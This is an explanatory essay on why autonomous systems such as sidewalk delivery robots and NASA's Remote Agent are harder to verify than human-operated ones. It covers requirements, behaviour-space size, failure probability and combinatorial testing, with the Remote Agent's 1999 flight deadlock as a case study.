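# Why autonomous systems are harder to verify than human-operated ones: the size of their behaviour space and the simulation of rare failures

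## What verification means, and what a human operator contributes

Verification establishes whether a system meets its stated requirements, by proof, testing or simulation. Engineers apply it to software in aircraft, spacecraft, railways and power plants, where an error can kill people. In most of these settings, a trained person stands by to handle whatever the software does not cover. An autonomous system works with little or no such help. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a system that decides for itself how to achieve the goals people give it. Engineers have no universally agreed definition, but the paper, written for a working group of the engineering association IEEE, finds some consensus on three characteristics: the system makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, people intervene little, and the surroundings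 are complex and unpredictable.

A sidewalk delivery robot, a small wheeled machine that carries a parcel along the pavement at walking pace, fits this description. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) describes it as suited to short trips with low-value goods through dense city districts, where it shares the pavement with pedestrians and can come into conflict with them. Its most important requirement is that it shall not strike a pedestrian.

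### Requirements

A requirement is a statement that the system's behaviour must satisfy. The one about pedestrians depends on the pedestrians as well as the robot, because a robot whose brakes pass every bench test may still hit a child who runs out from behind a van. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same requirement, that a test vehicle must not collide with pedestrians, to show why a verifier has to examine the vehicle and its surroundings together.

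"Shall not strike a pedestrian" is a safety property, which means it rules out a bad event. A liveness property requires that a good event eventually happen, such as the parcel arriving. One recorded collision is enough to show that the robot violated the safety property. Showing that it violated the liveness property takes a formal argument, because however long a recording is, the parcel might still arrive after it ends. The robot needs both kinds of requirement, because it could satisfy the safety property by never leaving the depot.

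Engineers then translate the general requirement into something they can build. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that the robot must stop at least ten feet (about three metres) from any pedestrian it sees. Even this simple rule involves three parts of the robot: the sensors and software that detect a pedestrian, the software that decides how to respond, and the motors and brakes that carry out the decision. An engineer may be able to verify each part separately, but combining the results into a claim about the whole robot is harder because camera signals and stopping distances are described in different terms.

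If the robot obeys the ten-foot rule in every run, verification has succeeded. But on a pavement two metres wide, the robot would halt for every passer-by, block the way for a wheelchair user and deliver nothing. The rule itself would be wrong. Validation is meant to find such errors by checking whether the requirements capture what people want. Pecheur (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, describes verification as doing things right and validation as doing the right things. Corso and colleagues use "verification" only for proof and call their own subject "safety validation", meaning checking a system against a safety property in a simulation of its operating environment. Leahy and colleagues count the same kind of simulation as verification. They differ only in naming, and the wider sense of verification is more convenient here.

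### The robot with a driver and without one

When a person drives a robot from a distance with a screen and a joystick, the software sends pictures to the operator and carries her commands to the wheels. Its requirements are short and checkable: when she steers left, the robot turns left, and when she brakes, it stops within a known distance. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) classes such a robot as not autonomous. If a control unit in the same body chooses the robot's moves instead, the robot becomes at least partly autonomous. There are many arrangements in between. The robot may plan its own path to a destination set by a remote controller, or it may drive itself while an operator, free to look away, stays ready to take over on request.

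*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports trials that make this comparison with a real robot. The robot and a walking person approach each other in a hallway 3.2 metres wide, and the robot moves aside, passes and returns to the middle. In some trials, navigation software steers the robot. In others, an operator performs the same manoeuvre by remote control, at a speed the experimenters fixed to keep the two kinds of trial comparable. Both kinds use the same robot, hallway and manoeuvre, and differ only in whether software or a person makes the decisions.

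The decisions are easy in a hallway, but on a street, roadworks may close the pavement and leave the carriageway as the only way round. The remote operator looks at the traffic and decides whether to drive round or turn back. No engineer wrote down in advance what she would do. Pecheur observed that even highly automated nuclear plants, power networks and assembly lines rely on people in this way when something goes wrong. He gave the rescue of Apollo 13, which the crew and a large ground team improvised with what they had, as the famous case.

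A human operator has training and perhaps a licence, but nobody has proved that she will judge well. Fisher and colleagues remark that engineers assume a trained driver, pilot or operator will behave professionally, and that no system requirement states this. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, had already found the same gap in aircraft certification. The safety argument usually assumes that a pilot with adequate information and controls will act to keep the aircraft safe, and the analysis rarely goes further. A University of Maryland dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, describes how naval aviation assesses the aircraft and the pilot separately. Engineers assess the risks of the aircraft, and a commanding officer designates the pilot as qualified, largely by trusting the decisions the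 pilot will make in unusual conditions.

When software replaces the operator, it has to make the judgements she made, and somebody has to verify them. The difficulty starts before testing, with writing the requirements. People expect a human decision-maker to do what is reasonable, but Leahy and colleagues point out that "reasonable" is hard to turn into a set of requirements, even when the right course seems obvious to a person on the spot. Fisher and colleagues add that nobody had specified the operator's part, so nobody has specified the behaviour of the software that replaces her. At the roadworks, for example, the requirements must state whether the robot may enter the carriageway, how large a gap in the traffic it needs, and how long it should wait before it returns home. Some requirements will also conflict with existing rules, because a competent driver occasionally breaks a rule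 to avoid a crash.

The naval dissertation reports what can happen when this work is not done. In flight tests, an autonomous system completed a task now reserved for qualified pilots when conditions were controlled, but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot relies on judgement. The tests covered one system on one task, so the result illustrates the gap without establishing its size.

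Human operators can still be unsafe. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports tests of collision force for robots meant for public spaces. One robot's autonomous mode aimed at a speed of 0.3 metres per second, while its remotely driven mode was faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. A human-operated robot was only ever partly verified, because society accepted the operator on the strength of a licence. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest licensing machines too, because a familiar routine such as a driving exam may build more trust than a technical checklist. It may well do so, but trusting a system is different from verifying it. An exam covers only a handful of situations, and for the rest the examiner relies on capabilities and attitudes that, as Fisher and colleagues note, existing regulations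 assume people have.

### Automation and autonomy

Engineers have long verified factory robot arms, which no one steers either, so the lack of a human operator cannot be the whole difficulty. Leahy and colleagues distinguish automated robots from autonomous ones by their surroundings. They class a robot in an assembly plant as automated, even if it works alone and its program is clever. The plant's owner strictly controls the environment and the conditions the robot may meet, so engineers can predict all of its behaviour, including its decisions.

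A delivery robot would count as autonomous even if its program were far simpler than the factory arm's, because it has to make its own choices among pedestrians, dogs, scaffolding and rain. Its designers do not know about some of what it will meet, so they cannot include it in a model.

Designers can, however, limit the conditions in which a system has to work. The car industry calls the place, weather, time of day and traffic for which a system is designed its operational design domain. For the delivery robot, this might be the dry pavements of one district between sunrise and sunset. Such limits make the robot's surroundings more like the factory arm's and show the verifier which conditions to cover, but the robot will still meet pedestrians whom nobody controls. The idea also suits roads better than other places. Leahy and colleagues observe that roads are relatively structured, whereas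 homes vary in different ways, and engineers still have to work out an equivalent for robots that operate in them.

### States, scenarios and the behaviour space

Verifiers use a few terms from mathematics to describe precisely what might happen on the pavement. A state is a full description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment: where the robot is, how fast it is moving, what its camera registers, where each pedestrian is standing and whether the ground is wet. A run is a sequence of states. The behaviour space is the set of all runs that the robot and its surroundings can produce together. A scenario is one course of events for testing the robot, such as a pedestrian walking towards it and then stepping to the wrong side.

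This space is very large even in a simplified case. Suppose that each second a pedestrian can stand still or take one step forward, back, left or right. Over ten seconds she has 5¹⁰ possible courses, nearly ten million. Adding a second pedestrian with the same options raises the number of combinations to about 95 trillion. Real people move continuously and cameras add errors of their own, so the true space is infinite.

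A human driver changes the portion of this space that the software must handle correctly, but she does not shrink the space itself, since pedestrians have the same freedom whoever steers. When she is at the joystick, the software must respond correctly to each of her commands. If she is removed, it must respond acceptably to every course that events may take.

### Three questions about failure

A failure is a run that violates the requirement. Corso and colleagues write the requirement as ψ and represent everything in the surroundings that may disrupt the robot at each moment as a sequence of disturbances x. A post by the Stanford AI Lab lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other people and vehicles, and the weather as typical disturbances. With the robot and its environment held fixed, the disturbances determine the run, written f(x), which is a failure if it does not satisfy ψ. A disturbance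 model assigns each sequence x a probability p(x), which engineers base on recorded data or expert judgement. A verifier can then ask three questions.

To find out whether the system can fail, the verifier searches for any x for which f(x) violates ψ. This search is called falsification, and a single collision in the simulator is enough to complete it.

To find the system's most probable failure, the verifier looks for the disturbance with the highest p(x) among all those that lead to a collision.

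*How often does it fail?* The answer is the failure probability, the chance under the disturbance model that a run violates the requirement. If the possible sequences form a list, it is the sum of p(x) over every x that ends in a collision:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x\,:\,f(x)\ \text{violates}\ \psi} p(x)$$

Suppose that the delivery robot can hit someone in only two ways. On five trips in a million, a pedestrian in dark clothes steps out at dusk and the camera misses her. On one trip in a million, a child runs out from behind a van too late for the brakes. Either event shows that the robot can fail. The most probable failure is the one at dusk, and the failure probability is six in a million. If the company moves its deliveries to the evening and the dusk encounter becomes twice as frequent, the failure probability rises to eleven in a million, even though the software is unchanged. A failure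 probability therefore depends on the disturbance model as well as the robot, and it is no more reliable than that model.

An engineer who wants to repair the robot needs examples of failure, preferably the likely ones, while a regulator deciding whether to allow it on the streets needs the probability of failure. For example, Leahy and colleagues give a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. A search that finds no collisions does not prove that the robot is safe, because the verifier may have looked in the wrong places. The Stanford AI Lab post leaves open how confident anyone can be in the system's safety after such a search. Only a proof that covers every x can establish that the robot never fails, and such proofs are difficult for large systems. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers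 finding failures and estimating their probability first, then formal methods.

### The positions in dispute

Pecheur argues that autonomy makes verification much harder, mainly because the program must already contain a response to any combination of events, but also because testers have more trouble controlling the program and repeating its runs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the main reason to think autonomy is not inherently harder to verify, which is that engineers can examine a program's choices in detail but have to trust a pilot's.

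One remedy, exhaustive checking, examines every possible run, but only of a simplified model. Another is to count failures in operation, which gives evidence from real streets but puts unverified robots on them while the count builds up. A third, rare-event simulation, makes collisions frequent in a simulator and then corrects the count to recover their true probability.

Three further disputes affect these remedies. Engineers disagree about whether a failure probability from a simulator holds outside it, and about whether designers can foresee abnormal situations well enough to specify a response to them. It is also uncertain whether methods developed for aircraft and vehicles work for agents built on language models, whose environment is mostly text and other software.

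## The case that autonomy makes verification harder

Pecheur starts from how testers check ordinary spacecraft software. They write a test harness, a program that feeds the software a prepared sequence of inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Ground operators of a conventional spacecraft start each routine with a command, so a tester can connect the harness to the command channel and test the routines one at a time. Pecheur argues that this method fails when the software takes over the operators' decisions, because the tester no longer has a command channel to use, the software must handle far more situations, and the same test can give different results when repeated.

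### Testing without a command channel

An autonomous controller reads its sensors, chooses an action and reads the sensors again to see the effect, with no person in between. Engineers call this closing the control loop on board. Suppose a tester wants to check the delivery robot's brakes. If a remote operator drives the robot, the tester can send the brake command at any speed and place she likes. The self-driving robot takes no brake command, so she has to stage a scene that leads its software to brake, perhaps with an actor who steps out of a doorway. If the robot detects the actor early and slows down, the test doesn't check the braking she intended.

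NASA flew the Remote Agent, an autonomous controller, on its Deep Space One spacecraft in May 1999. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that testing a thruster failure during a turn took at least six hours, because the spacecraft first turned about six hours into the scenario and the testers could not start there. They attribute the delay to a lack of tools for writing new scenarios, and they thought the problem would be easy to fix.

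Earlier spacecraft also used closed loops. Bernard and colleagues point out that conventional software for attitude control (keeping the spacecraft pointed the right way) and fault protection also acts on the spacecraft's current state without a direct command. They consider the Remote Agent's behaviour "not qualitatively different". Pecheur's contrast therefore applies most clearly to activities that operators used to command step by step, such as taking pictures and firing the main engine.

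### Counting the situations

Autonomous software must contain in advance the responses an operator would have chosen on the spot. Pecheur adds that the right response may depend on the system's current configuration and, if the system adapts, on its history. Each of these factors multiplies the number of cases to verify.

A small example shows how fast. Suppose that the delivery robot makes ten decisions on each trip, and that ten yes-or-no conditions may matter at each one: whether the pavement is wet, whether the battery is low, whether someone is standing in the way, and so on. Ten conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Over ten decisions, the number of possible histories is

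$$(2^{10})^{10} = 2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

A simulator running a billion trips a second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years to try each history once, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

If a human operator instead controls the system with a fixed list of fifty commands, the tester needs 51,200 runs to check each command under all 1,024 combinations of conditions. The same simulator finishes them in about fifty millionths of a second.

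Most of this enormous difference comes from one assumption. The larger count supposes that the robot's response at each decision may depend on everything that happened at the earlier ones, while the smaller count supposes that each command works the same way whatever came before it. If the robot remembers less, the number of cases falls steeply:

| What the robot's response depends on | Cases to try | Time at a billion runs a second |
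|---|---|---|
| The present conditions only | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| The present conditions and those at the previous decision | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| The present conditions and those at the four previous decisions | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| The conditions at all ten decisions | about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ years |

The operator's commands can also interact. If one command leaves the robot in a condition that changes the effect of the next, the tester has to consider their order, and a list of fifty commands allows nearly 10¹⁷ sequences of ten. A human-operated system avoids this growth in test cases only if its commands are largely independent.

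The count also assumes that every condition can change freely between decisions. A pavement that is wet at the start of a trip usually stays wet, and fixing that condition for the whole trip cuts the number of histories by a factor of 512. Finally, the count assumes that each history needs its own test. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to add two 64-bit numbers, far more than the robot's 2¹⁰⁰ histories, but engineers don't try them all because they know the circuit applies the same rule to every digit. Testing all of the robot's histories is impossible, but a tester might understand the program well enough to let one test stand for many.

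Other simplifications also make the example too optimistic. Distances and speeds can take many values, not just yes or no, and no realistic simulator completes a billion trips a second. On one of the most faithful test benches for Deep Space One, Bernard and colleagues could run only ten tests in four weeks. At that rate, even the 1,024 cases in the first row of the table would take almost eight years.

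Real systems reach such numbers even without a long history. In *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, Lindsey and Pecheur studied a diagnosis program for the propulsion system of a prototype space vehicle. Their model of the propulsion system had about 10⁵⁵ states, each a combination of component settings at a single moment. To search it, they had to write a script limiting which commands and faults could occur. They restate Pecheur's three reasons but put the range of situations first.

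### The same test with a different result

An autonomous controller usually consists of several parts that run at the same time, such as one that makes plans and another that carries them out. These parts run as threads, which are separate streams of instructions. When threads share a processor, a scheduler switches between them, and tiny delays can change when it switches. The threads may then act in a different order even when the inputs are the same.

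Even short concurrent programs can run their steps in many different orders. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A tester who repeats a test a hundred times sees at most a hundred of these orders, and may well see the same few repeatedly because the delays on her test bench vary little. Pecheur concludes that a successful run does not guarantee correct behaviour even in the scenario tested.

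He also calls this a well-known issue with concurrent systems, whose parts run simultaneously. An airline booking system has it too. Autonomy makes it worse to the extent that the controller needs more interacting parts inside the machine, where the tester can't reach them.

### How the Remote Agent team chose its tests

The Remote Agent let operators give a spacecraft goals, such as photographing certain asteroids during the next week and running the engine for 90 per cent of the time. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive broke the tasks into commands, and a diagnosis program watched for faults and suggested repairs. Testers of traditional flight software try to exercise every path through the program. In *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) judged this infeasible for software that had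 to respond well in an "immense number of situations", so they tested it on chosen scenarios instead.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the testers began with the two scenarios they expected to fly, one lasting twelve hours and the other six days. They then varied the goals, the timing and severity of faults, and the replies from the rest of the spacecraft's software. They ran most of these variations on cheap, fast simulators and saved the scarce realistic benches for the expected course of events and for checks on the spacecraft's safety. According to Bernard and colleagues, the team ran about 269 tests of the planner on workstations and more than 300 tests on the simplest flight-like bench, and repeated both sets for six releases of the software. They ran only two tests on the most faithful bench. Four engineers, each working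 half-time, completed the testing in six months.

The team tested the planner so that every pair of parameter values appeared together in at least one test. With ten yes-or-no parameters, six well-chosen tests cover every pair, while covering every combination takes 1,024. Nayak and colleagues credit the method with finding most of the 211 problems that testers reported in the planner during 1998.

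But the formal tests missed some problems, which led the team to make 22 further requests for changes to the planner in 1999. In most of these cases the planner worked correctly but ran out of time before it found a plan. One problem depended on three quantities: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next chance came to photograph asteroids for navigation, and how long the spacecraft took to turn towards the first asteroid. Tests that cover pairs of values cannot reliably catch a failure that depends on three. The testers had also assumed that turns lasted at most twenty minutes, but some took over an hour. In March 1999 the mission's managers set new limits that led the team to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one, which removed the slack that had made planning easy.

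With little time left, the team concentrated on whether the planner could always produce a new plan when a fault made one necessary. A fault could occur in any of the 172,800 seconds of the two days. Using their knowledge of the planner, the engineers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and wrote 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests exposed two new bugs and indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times, roughly a quarter of an hour in total, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

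Bernard and colleagues describe the reduction from 172,800 cases to 88 as more than four orders of magnitude, although it is a factor of about two thousand. The reduction is still large, and the engineers achieved it by finding the moments when the planner's behaviour changed. They did this by hand, for one scenario, after the software had stopped changing.

Fixing bugs created a further problem because each fix changed a program that had already passed several rounds of tests. A board of senior project members had to approve every change, and it became steadily more reluctant to do so as the flight approached. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the scenario so that the bug would not matter.

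### The flight of May 1999

Data radioed from the spacecraft confirmed at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May that the Remote Agent had started its two-day run. Almost at once, the planner surprised its makers because its search for a plan followed a different path from the one it had taken on the ground. The spacecraft held a different file of asteroids, so the planner was solving a problem that it had not been given in testing, which it did correctly.

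At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had failed to switch off the engine on schedule. Pecheur writes in a short account that the experiment stopped a few hours after it began, but according to the times Nayak and colleagues give, the team discovered the problem about twenty hours in. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan because two of its threads were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other.

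The programmers had left out a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads may not interrupt, so the result depended on which of two threads ran first. The threads had reached this point thousands of times on the ground, but never in the wrong order. They did so in flight, after what Pecheur describes as a year of extensive testing. Two years earlier, another group had found an identical bug elsewhere in the executive by exhaustively checking a simplified model.

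The spacecraft was in no danger. Ground controllers sent the executive simple commands to find out what was wrong, then ended the run with about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives complete. By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause, and overnight it wrote a repair and a new six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. The mission's managers accepted the scenario but rejected the repair because the team had not tested it enough. They preferred a known bug that was unlikely to recur within six hours to a fix that might have unknown effects. On Friday the Remote Agent flew again with the bug still in it. A message from the engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, which then inferred the wrong engine state. The error did no harm, and the run completed the remaining objectives.

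Pecheur's example of the deadlock illustrates his point about concurrency very well, because it happened in flight after thousands of good results on the ground. It is weaker evidence that autonomous systems face too many situations to test. The deadlock needed only unlucky timing, and an ordinary program with two threads and the same omission could have stopped in the same way. The planner's troubles before the flight are better evidence, because they came from combinations of circumstances that the tests had missed. The unfamiliar asteroid file counts somewhat against the claim, since the planner handled it even though nobody had tested that case.

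### "Near-infinite state systems"

By 2010 the argument had reached military planning, in stronger terms. In the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, wrote that high levels of adaptability and autonomy produce "near-infinite state systems". He argued that such a system can receive so many different inputs that testers can try only an insignificant fraction of them. Existing methods therefore could not verify it, and nobody could certify it for more than comparatively trivial uses. Dahm thought new methods might take a decade or more. Meanwhile, an adversary willing to skip certification could field such systems first.

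Since no number is close to infinity, "nearly infinite" is best read as claiming that the share of cases anyone can test is close to zero. In the example of the delivery robot, a year of simulation at a billion trips a second would cover about one history in 40 trillion. But 64-bit addition shows that a system can be verifiable even when only a tiny share of its cases can be tested. Dahm's conclusion also requires that engineers have no reliable way to group the cases, which he asserts without examining a particular system. He was making a case for research spending. According to a notice in the report, its conclusions are the chief scientist's own and not necessarily the official position of the Air Force.

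In *Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2016), the Airbus engineers Helle, Schamai and Strobel later gave a list of causes similar to Pecheur's: a complex environment, which designers may only partly know in advance; complex software, which puts together its own courses of action; and non-deterministic behaviour. They leave out the missing command channel. They also attribute non-determinism to learning, whereas Pecheur attributes it to the timing of threads. A robot that learns in service might keep well away from dogs in its first week but, after meeting fifty placid ones, pass much closer in its second.

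The two causes need different remedies. Engineers can switch off a robot's learning before they release it, so that its response to a dog stays as they tested it, but this does not control the timing of threads. The Remote Agent worked from models that people had written, and it still behaved differently in flight than in tests.

Helle and colleagues argue that learning in service also undermines two standard verification methods. A proof made at design time cannot account for what the system learns later, and a test is informative only if the system behaves in the field as it did in testing. Both objections are sound, but they apply only to systems that keep learning after release, and not all autonomous systems do.

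Helle and colleagues report a consensus that autonomy makes complex systems harder to test. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because their paper is a literature review that cites both Pecheur and Dahm, and Pecheur also co-wrote the paper on the propulsion model. These works give good reasons to expect autonomous systems to be harder to verify, and the Remote Agent provides one detailed case. But none of them compares the cost of verifying an autonomous system with that of verifying a human-operated one that does the same job, so they don't show how large the difference is.

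### More behaviours, less control and stricter targets

The claim that autonomy makes verification harder can mean that the system has more behaviours, that testers have less control over it, or that it has to meet a stricter target. A system can have any of these difficulties without the others. A chess program faces an astronomical number of possible games, but a tester can set up any position, and a blunder injures nobody. A remotely driven robot may have only a few commands, yet a threading fault can make it carry out a command on one run and fail to on the next. An emergency brake that follows a single rule is simple and repeatable, but it must almost never fail if no driver is there to brake instead.

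These claims are worth separating because they require different work from the tester. When a system has more behaviours, she has to group cases or sample them. When she lacks control, she has to change the test bench so that she can decide when a fault occurs and which thread runs first. A stricter target doesn't change the system or the bench, but she needs much more evidence before she can declare success.

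Separately from his three reasons, Pecheur argues that autonomous software must be even more reliable than existing critical software, because little or no human supervision remains to notice an unexpected failure and act on it. Suppose that the delivery robot's software makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 10,000, and that a remote supervisor catches 99 of every 100 such mistakes. Harm then occurs on one trip in a million. If the company removes the supervisor and wants the same safety, the software alone must reach one in a million, a hundredfold improvement, even though the streets and the robot's tasks have not changed. If the supervisor had caught only half of the mistakes, the software would need only a twofold improvement. The added burden therefore depends on how good the supervision was, which engineers may not know because nobody wrote the operator's part into the requirements.

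The Remote Agent's makers watched it around the clock during its flight. Ground controllers could shut it down with a single command, and so could the spacecraft's older fault-protection software. People noticed the deadlock because they were looking at the engine data. Pecheur mentions spacecraft that lose radio contact when they pass behind a planet. In that situation, the engine could have kept running without anyone noticing.

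Engineers often compensate for the lack of a human supervisor by adding spare hardware, since two pumps seldom wear out at the same moment. Pecheur warns that backup copies do not work for software, which fails almost entirely because of design mistakes. A second copy of the program contains the same mistake and is likely to fail along with the first. The Space Shuttle's designers dealt with this by giving the on-board computers different software, which meant engineers had a second program to write and verify.

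## The case that autonomy is not inherently harder to verify

Engineers trust a circuit that adds 64-bit numbers, although they can test only a tiny share of its possible inputs. Similarly, a tester tries a word-counting program on an empty message, a single word, two spaces in a row and a few other cases, and trusts it with the rest.

*Autonomy software verification and validation might not be as hard as it seems* (Gat, 2004) applies this reasoning to spacecraft. Erann Gat worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which helped to build the Remote Agent. He accepts that verifying autonomy software is partly an unsolved problem, but he thinks people exaggerate the difficulty. He argues that every non-trivial program has too many states to search, yet engineers still test traditional spacecraft software. They do this by dividing its states into a manageable number of equivalence classes,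 groups of states within which the program behaves in qualitatively the same way. Gat proposes testing autonomy software the same way.

### Six classes instead of a trillion cases

Suppose that the delivery robot's speed controller takes four readings: the robot's speed, its target speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the slope of the pavement. If each reading has 1,000 possible values, there are 1,000⁴ = 10¹² combinations. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 32 years. But the program only goes down a short list of conditions and acts on the first one that holds:

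| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| The slope is too steep for the brakes | Stop and call for help |
| The obstacle is within the stopping distance | Brake fully |
| The obstacle is within twice the stopping distance | Slow down |
| The robot is slower than its target speed | Speed up |
| The robot is faster than its target speed | Ease off |
| The robot is at its target speed | Hold the speed |

Each row is a class, so the trillion combinations fall into six classes. A tester might try one typical case from each class and several at the borders, where programmers often make mistakes, for a total of about thirty tests.

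These thirty tests are enough only if the program treats all members of a class alike. Suppose it calculates the stopping distance by squaring the speed in centimetres per second, and stores the square in a space that holds numbers up to 65,535. At 255 centimetres per second, the square is 65,025 and the robot brakes correctly. At 256, the square is 65,536, which doesn't fit, so the stored number wraps round to zero and the program calculates a stopping distance of zero. The second row of the table therefore contains two classes, and a test of full braking at walking pace would pass even though the robot would not brake in time if it ran away down a ramp.

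A similar error caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. Its software failed to convert a number because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than the earlier Ariane 4's. This was ordinary flight software, so the risk of drawing the classes wrongly is not unique to autonomy. A standard way to reduce that risk is to read the code and look for places where the behaviour might change.

Engineers can also design a system to have few classes. The delivery robot could remember only which of four modes it is in (travelling, waiting, finding another route or going home), instead of responding to the whole trip, with its 2¹⁰⁰ histories. With ten yes-or-no conditions, that leaves 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 combinations, and a tester can set each one directly. The robot would lose some ability, since it might try the same blocked pavement twice, but its makers can decide whether the extra memory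 is worth the extra verification.

Pecheur, who argues that autonomy is harder to verify, concedes that when engineers write autonomy software with conventional programming techniques, analysing it mathematically raises much the same issues as analysing communication protocols or safety-critical controllers. The main obstacle in all of them is reducing a complicated program to a model small enough to analyse. He does not extend the concession to testing by scenarios, or to programs like the Remote Agent's planner, which decide what to do by reasoning from a model of the spacecraft.

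In *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, published the same year as Gat's paper, Menzies and Pecheur (2004) take a similar position to Gat's. They write that AI software is still software and that the usual methods still apply to it. But they expect the job to be much bigger, because they consider the range of situations to test "incomparably larger" and warn that testers find it very hard to tell how much of that range they have covered.

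### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

Gat's method is practical only if there are few classes. One way to check is to count how many conditions must coincide for a program to fail. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a machine that failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who tried every setting of each control, but never these two together, would have missed the failure.

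The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement laboratory where Richard Kuhn works, began to study such failures in 1999. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) brought together the results for several kinds of software. The share in the table for the NASA system comes from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010).

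| Software | Evidence | Failures that needed only one or two conditions | Most conditions any failure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices recalled over 15 years | 109 recalls | 97% | 4 |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Bug reports on early releases | More than 70% | 6 |
| Scientific data system at NASA Goddard | 329 error reports | 93% | No more than 6 |

In the NASA system, a single condition triggered 67 per cent of the failures, and combinations of three or fewer triggered 98 per cent. This implies that about seven of the 329 reports involved failures that needed four or more.

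These figures may be too low or too high. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, only 109 had records detailed enough for the researchers to count the conditions behind the failure. The other two-thirds may include the most complicated failures, which are the hardest to describe. Engineers may also never reproduce a failure that needs nine conditions, in which case they cannot record its cause. On the other hand, when a browser or server report was unclear, Kuhn and colleagues assumed that the failure needed every condition the report mentioned, so some failures counted as needing six conditions may have needed fewer.

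The way programmers write code makes the pattern plausible. A faulty line usually runs only when an input satisfies a few "if" statements, each of which checks one or two variables. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the example of a fault that the program reaches only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, whatever the values of the other variables.

### Covering every small combination

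If no failure needs more than three conditions to trigger it, a tester can find them all without trying every possible combination of settings. The Remote Agent team tested every pair of values, and the tester extends their method to every combination of three. Mathematicians call a set of tests that includes all these combinations a covering array, and engineers call the method combinatorial interaction testing.

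Suppose that 20 factors affect the delivery robot and each has three levels, such as daylight, dusk and dark. There are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 possible settings, about 3.5 billion. The number of three-way combinations is far smaller:

$$\binom{20}{3} \times 3^3 = 1{,}140 \times 27 = 30{,}780$$

One test sets all 20 factors, so it covers 1,140 of these combinations at once. If no two tests repeated a combination, 27 tests would cover them all. Some overlap is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that a real array may need two or three times the minimum, or about eighty tests at most. To cover all six-way combinations, the tester needs at least 729 tests, and in practice a multiple of that. If simulated trips take little computing time, she can still run them all.

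NIST now calls the pattern in the failure data the "interaction rule". Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds "within reason" and says there is no guarantee of finding every defect. Testing only pairs is much weaker, and Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn that it may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs, or more.

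The method also depends on Gat's classes. The tester reduced light to three levels because she expected the robot to behave the same way throughout dusk. If the robot fails only during the five minutes when the street lamps come on, even an array that covers every six-way combination may miss the failure.

### Results from planners and cars

The Remote Agent is the one autonomous system in Kuhn and colleagues' review. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) classifies 193 bugs by the kind of test that found them. Tests that changed one value at a time from a standard case found 104, and tests that covered every pair of values found another 25. The team found the remaining 64 in other ways, including by accident during development.

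The tests found 88 per cent of the bugs that made the planner produce a wrong plan or no plan in time, but only half of the bugs in its search engine and interfaces. Smith and colleagues did not work out how many conditions had to combine to trigger each missed bug, so an array that covered larger combinations might have found many of them or very few. They say that even after the planner's successful flight, they had no objective measure of its reliability.

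Researchers have since tried the method on driving software. *ComOpT* (2021) presents a tool that generates combinations of road layouts and traffic to test Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. In simulation, Apollo hit pedestrians crossing the road in some situations and could not make a simple right turn in others. Covering combinations can therefore expose serious failures, but this result does not show what share of Apollo's failures the tests found.

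NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page updated in June 2026, quotes two experiments that come closer to measuring this. Klück, Li, Tao and Wotawa (2023) compared combinatorial testing of automated driving functions with random testing and with a guided search for failures. Tests that covered three-way combinations found every type of fault on the experimenters' list, while the other two methods did not always do so. Birkemeyer and colleagues (2022) tested driver-assistance systems using mutants, which are copies of a program with small errors planted in them. Sampling scenarios to cover interactions significantly reduced the testing effort without making the tests less effective at detecting mutants.

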